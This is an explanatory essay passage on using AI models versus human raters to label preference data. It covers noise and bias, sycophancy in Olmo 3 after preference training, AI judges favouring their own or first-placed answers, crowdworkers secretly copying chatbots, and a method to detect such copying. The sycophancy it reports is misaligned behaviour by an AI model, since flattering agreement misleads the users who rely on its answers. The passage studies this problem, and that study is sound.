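Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time and the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose also that a model picks the better answer for 90 per cent of pairs, but always gets the other 10 per cent wrong because it overrates long answers. Matching the model takes a majority vote of nine raters, which costs at least $9, compared with a cent for the model. A majority of 21 raters is right 97 per cent of the time, while asking the model 21 times still gives 90 per cent.

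Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this account of human labels in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They studied 10,461 comparisons that Miranda and colleagues had collected, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. GPT-4's choices predicted a person's choices better than a second expert's did, as one would expect if individual experts are noisy. But after they controlled for GPT-4's choices, two people's choices still had more in common with each other than a person's choices had with a second set of GPT-4's. People evidently shared some judgement that GPT-4's labels didn't capture.

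Olmo 3 is a possible example of bias in machine-made preferences. Its seven-billion-parameter version agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after the preference stage as before it, and later reinforcement learning didn't fix this. Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that training only on pairs judged by GPT produced less sycophancy than training only on pairs in which the larger model's answer was always marked as preferred. An AI judge's preference for flattery therefore can't be the whole explanation. The choice of models that write the answers can also introduce a bias, even when no judge compares the answers.

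That study did not include a comparison with human labels, which might also have produced sycophancy. Human raters share biases too, such as a preference for confident answers, so it is too generous to call human labels in general "low-bias".

A consistent bias can be easy to correct once developers find it. AI judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so NVIDIA put each of Nemotron 3 Nano's answers first in one comparison and second in another. NVIDIA also noticed that some of the models writing its example answers occasionally promoted nationalistic views, and it removed those examples by searching for phrases such as "our nation" and "our values". A bias without such obvious signs is much harder to remove.

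Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that bias can be less harmful than noise. They compared their model's labels with an equally accurate set whose errors were random. Llama performed much better with the model's own labels, perhaps because their errors followed a pattern that fitted what it already understood. They put the labelled examples in the prompt, which had room for at most 160 in the helpfulness task. With so few examples, random errors have little chance to cancel out.

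The textbook also reports that AI judges tend to prefer their own answers to other models', which distorts comparisons between the two. When both answers come from the model in training, the judge might favour the one more like its own writing. If it chose that answer 55 per cent of the time when the two were otherwise equal, the gap in reward would be 0.2 points, and ideal training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that answer by about seven. Developers who use the same judge could then end up with models that write alike. NVIDIA's judge was trained on human comparisons, which may reduce this effect, but it started out as a Qwen model and could retain some of Qwen's preferences.

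### When the rater asks a chatbot

Some of the feedback that companies buy from people may come from models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which estimated that as many as 40 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarization task. Writing a summary takes longer than choosing between two answers, so these workers were probably more tempted to use a model than people doing ordinary RLHF work. Schaeffer and colleagues still ran into the problem in 2026 when they tried to collect human metaphors.

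Data companies forbid workers to use AI because their customers are paying for human expertise, and some monitor workers' computers. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose job was to find tasks that chatbots couldn't do. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the revised prompt sounded machine-written and, if it did, had the chatbot make it sound more human.

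Copying does more harm than its share of the labels suggests, because the copies all contain the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a majority of 21 independent raters was right 97 per cent of the time. Suppose six of them copy the model without the buyer knowing. On the pairs that the model gets wrong, which are the ones where human judgement is needed, a correct majority now requires at least 11 of the other 15 raters to be right. The chance of that is 52 per cent, little better than chance.

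Programs that detect AI writing can't tell whether a rater used AI if the rater only chooses between A and B. Zhang and colleagues look for agreement between raters that a model's choices can't explain. The buyer of the labels has a model label the same comparisons. For each rater, the method then measures how often that rater and another make the same choice on the same comparison. From this it subtracts how often their choices match on two different comparisons that the model labeled the same way.

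Suppose the model picks A in every comparison in a group, while careful raters pick A in 70 per cent of them and B in the rest. Suppose too that two careful raters always agree when they judge the same comparison. When they judge different comparisons, their answers match 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Their score is the difference between 100 and 58 per cent, or 0.42. A rater who copies the model always picks A, so they match a careful rater 70 per cent of the time whether the comparisons are the same or different, and their score is zero.

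To test their method on preference data, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the raters in Miranda and colleagues' data with simulated cheats, including ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen real rater higher than a randomly chosen cheat. Their method did so 85 per cent of the time, and four others did so between 65 and 70 per cent of the time. In the worst tenth of trials, the other methods could do worse than random guessing.

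Some real raters still scored lower than the average cheat, either because their comparisons were hard or because they had been cheating too. The method works best when the buyer uses the same model as the cheat. It is designed to catch people who simply copy some or all of their answers. A rater who reads both answers, asks a chatbot and combines its opinion with their own is much harder to catch, and it isn't obvious whether that choice should count as human.

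### When people write the rules and models apply them

A written rule can convey a preference very efficiently. The model that failed to infer a preference for poems about the sun would probably have succeeded if its prompt had included "Prefer poems that mention the sun." To learn the same preference from comparisons, it would have needed enough examples to rule out other preferences that could explain the same choices.

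A company can also revise a principle and have a model relabel an entire dataset overnight, whereas collecting new human comparisons takes weeks. But somebody first has to notice that the principle is out of date. New raters bring their current views without anyone writing them down. They can also bring a wider range of views. Thousands of people contributed to HelpSteer3, while a set of principles may have only a few authors.

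The model that applies a principle determines what the principle means in each case. Two people who agree that a chatbot should avoid encouraging harm may disagree about whether it should explain how to fast for three days. The model's labels will settle the question in thousands of comparisons, and the people who wrote the principle may never see any of them. Wen and colleagues accept that even if a model supplied all the labels, people would still have to write the principles and check that models interpret them as intended.

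Having people check a sample of a model's judgments is affordable but can miss rare problems. If a model judges 100,000 pairs, people could review 1,000 of them for about $10,000. If they found errors in 5 per cent, the true rate would probably be between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. But if the model consistently misapplied the principle on a subject that made up half a per cent of the pairs, the sample would include only about five examples. Developers would have to have people review extra pairs from subjects where they expected trouble.

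People can also object to an answer for reasons that aren't in the rubric. A curator might reject a list of five mysterious artefacts because two of them are too fragile to travel. None of the ten criteria in the museum rubric covers fragility, so a model that applied them exactly could give the list full marks.
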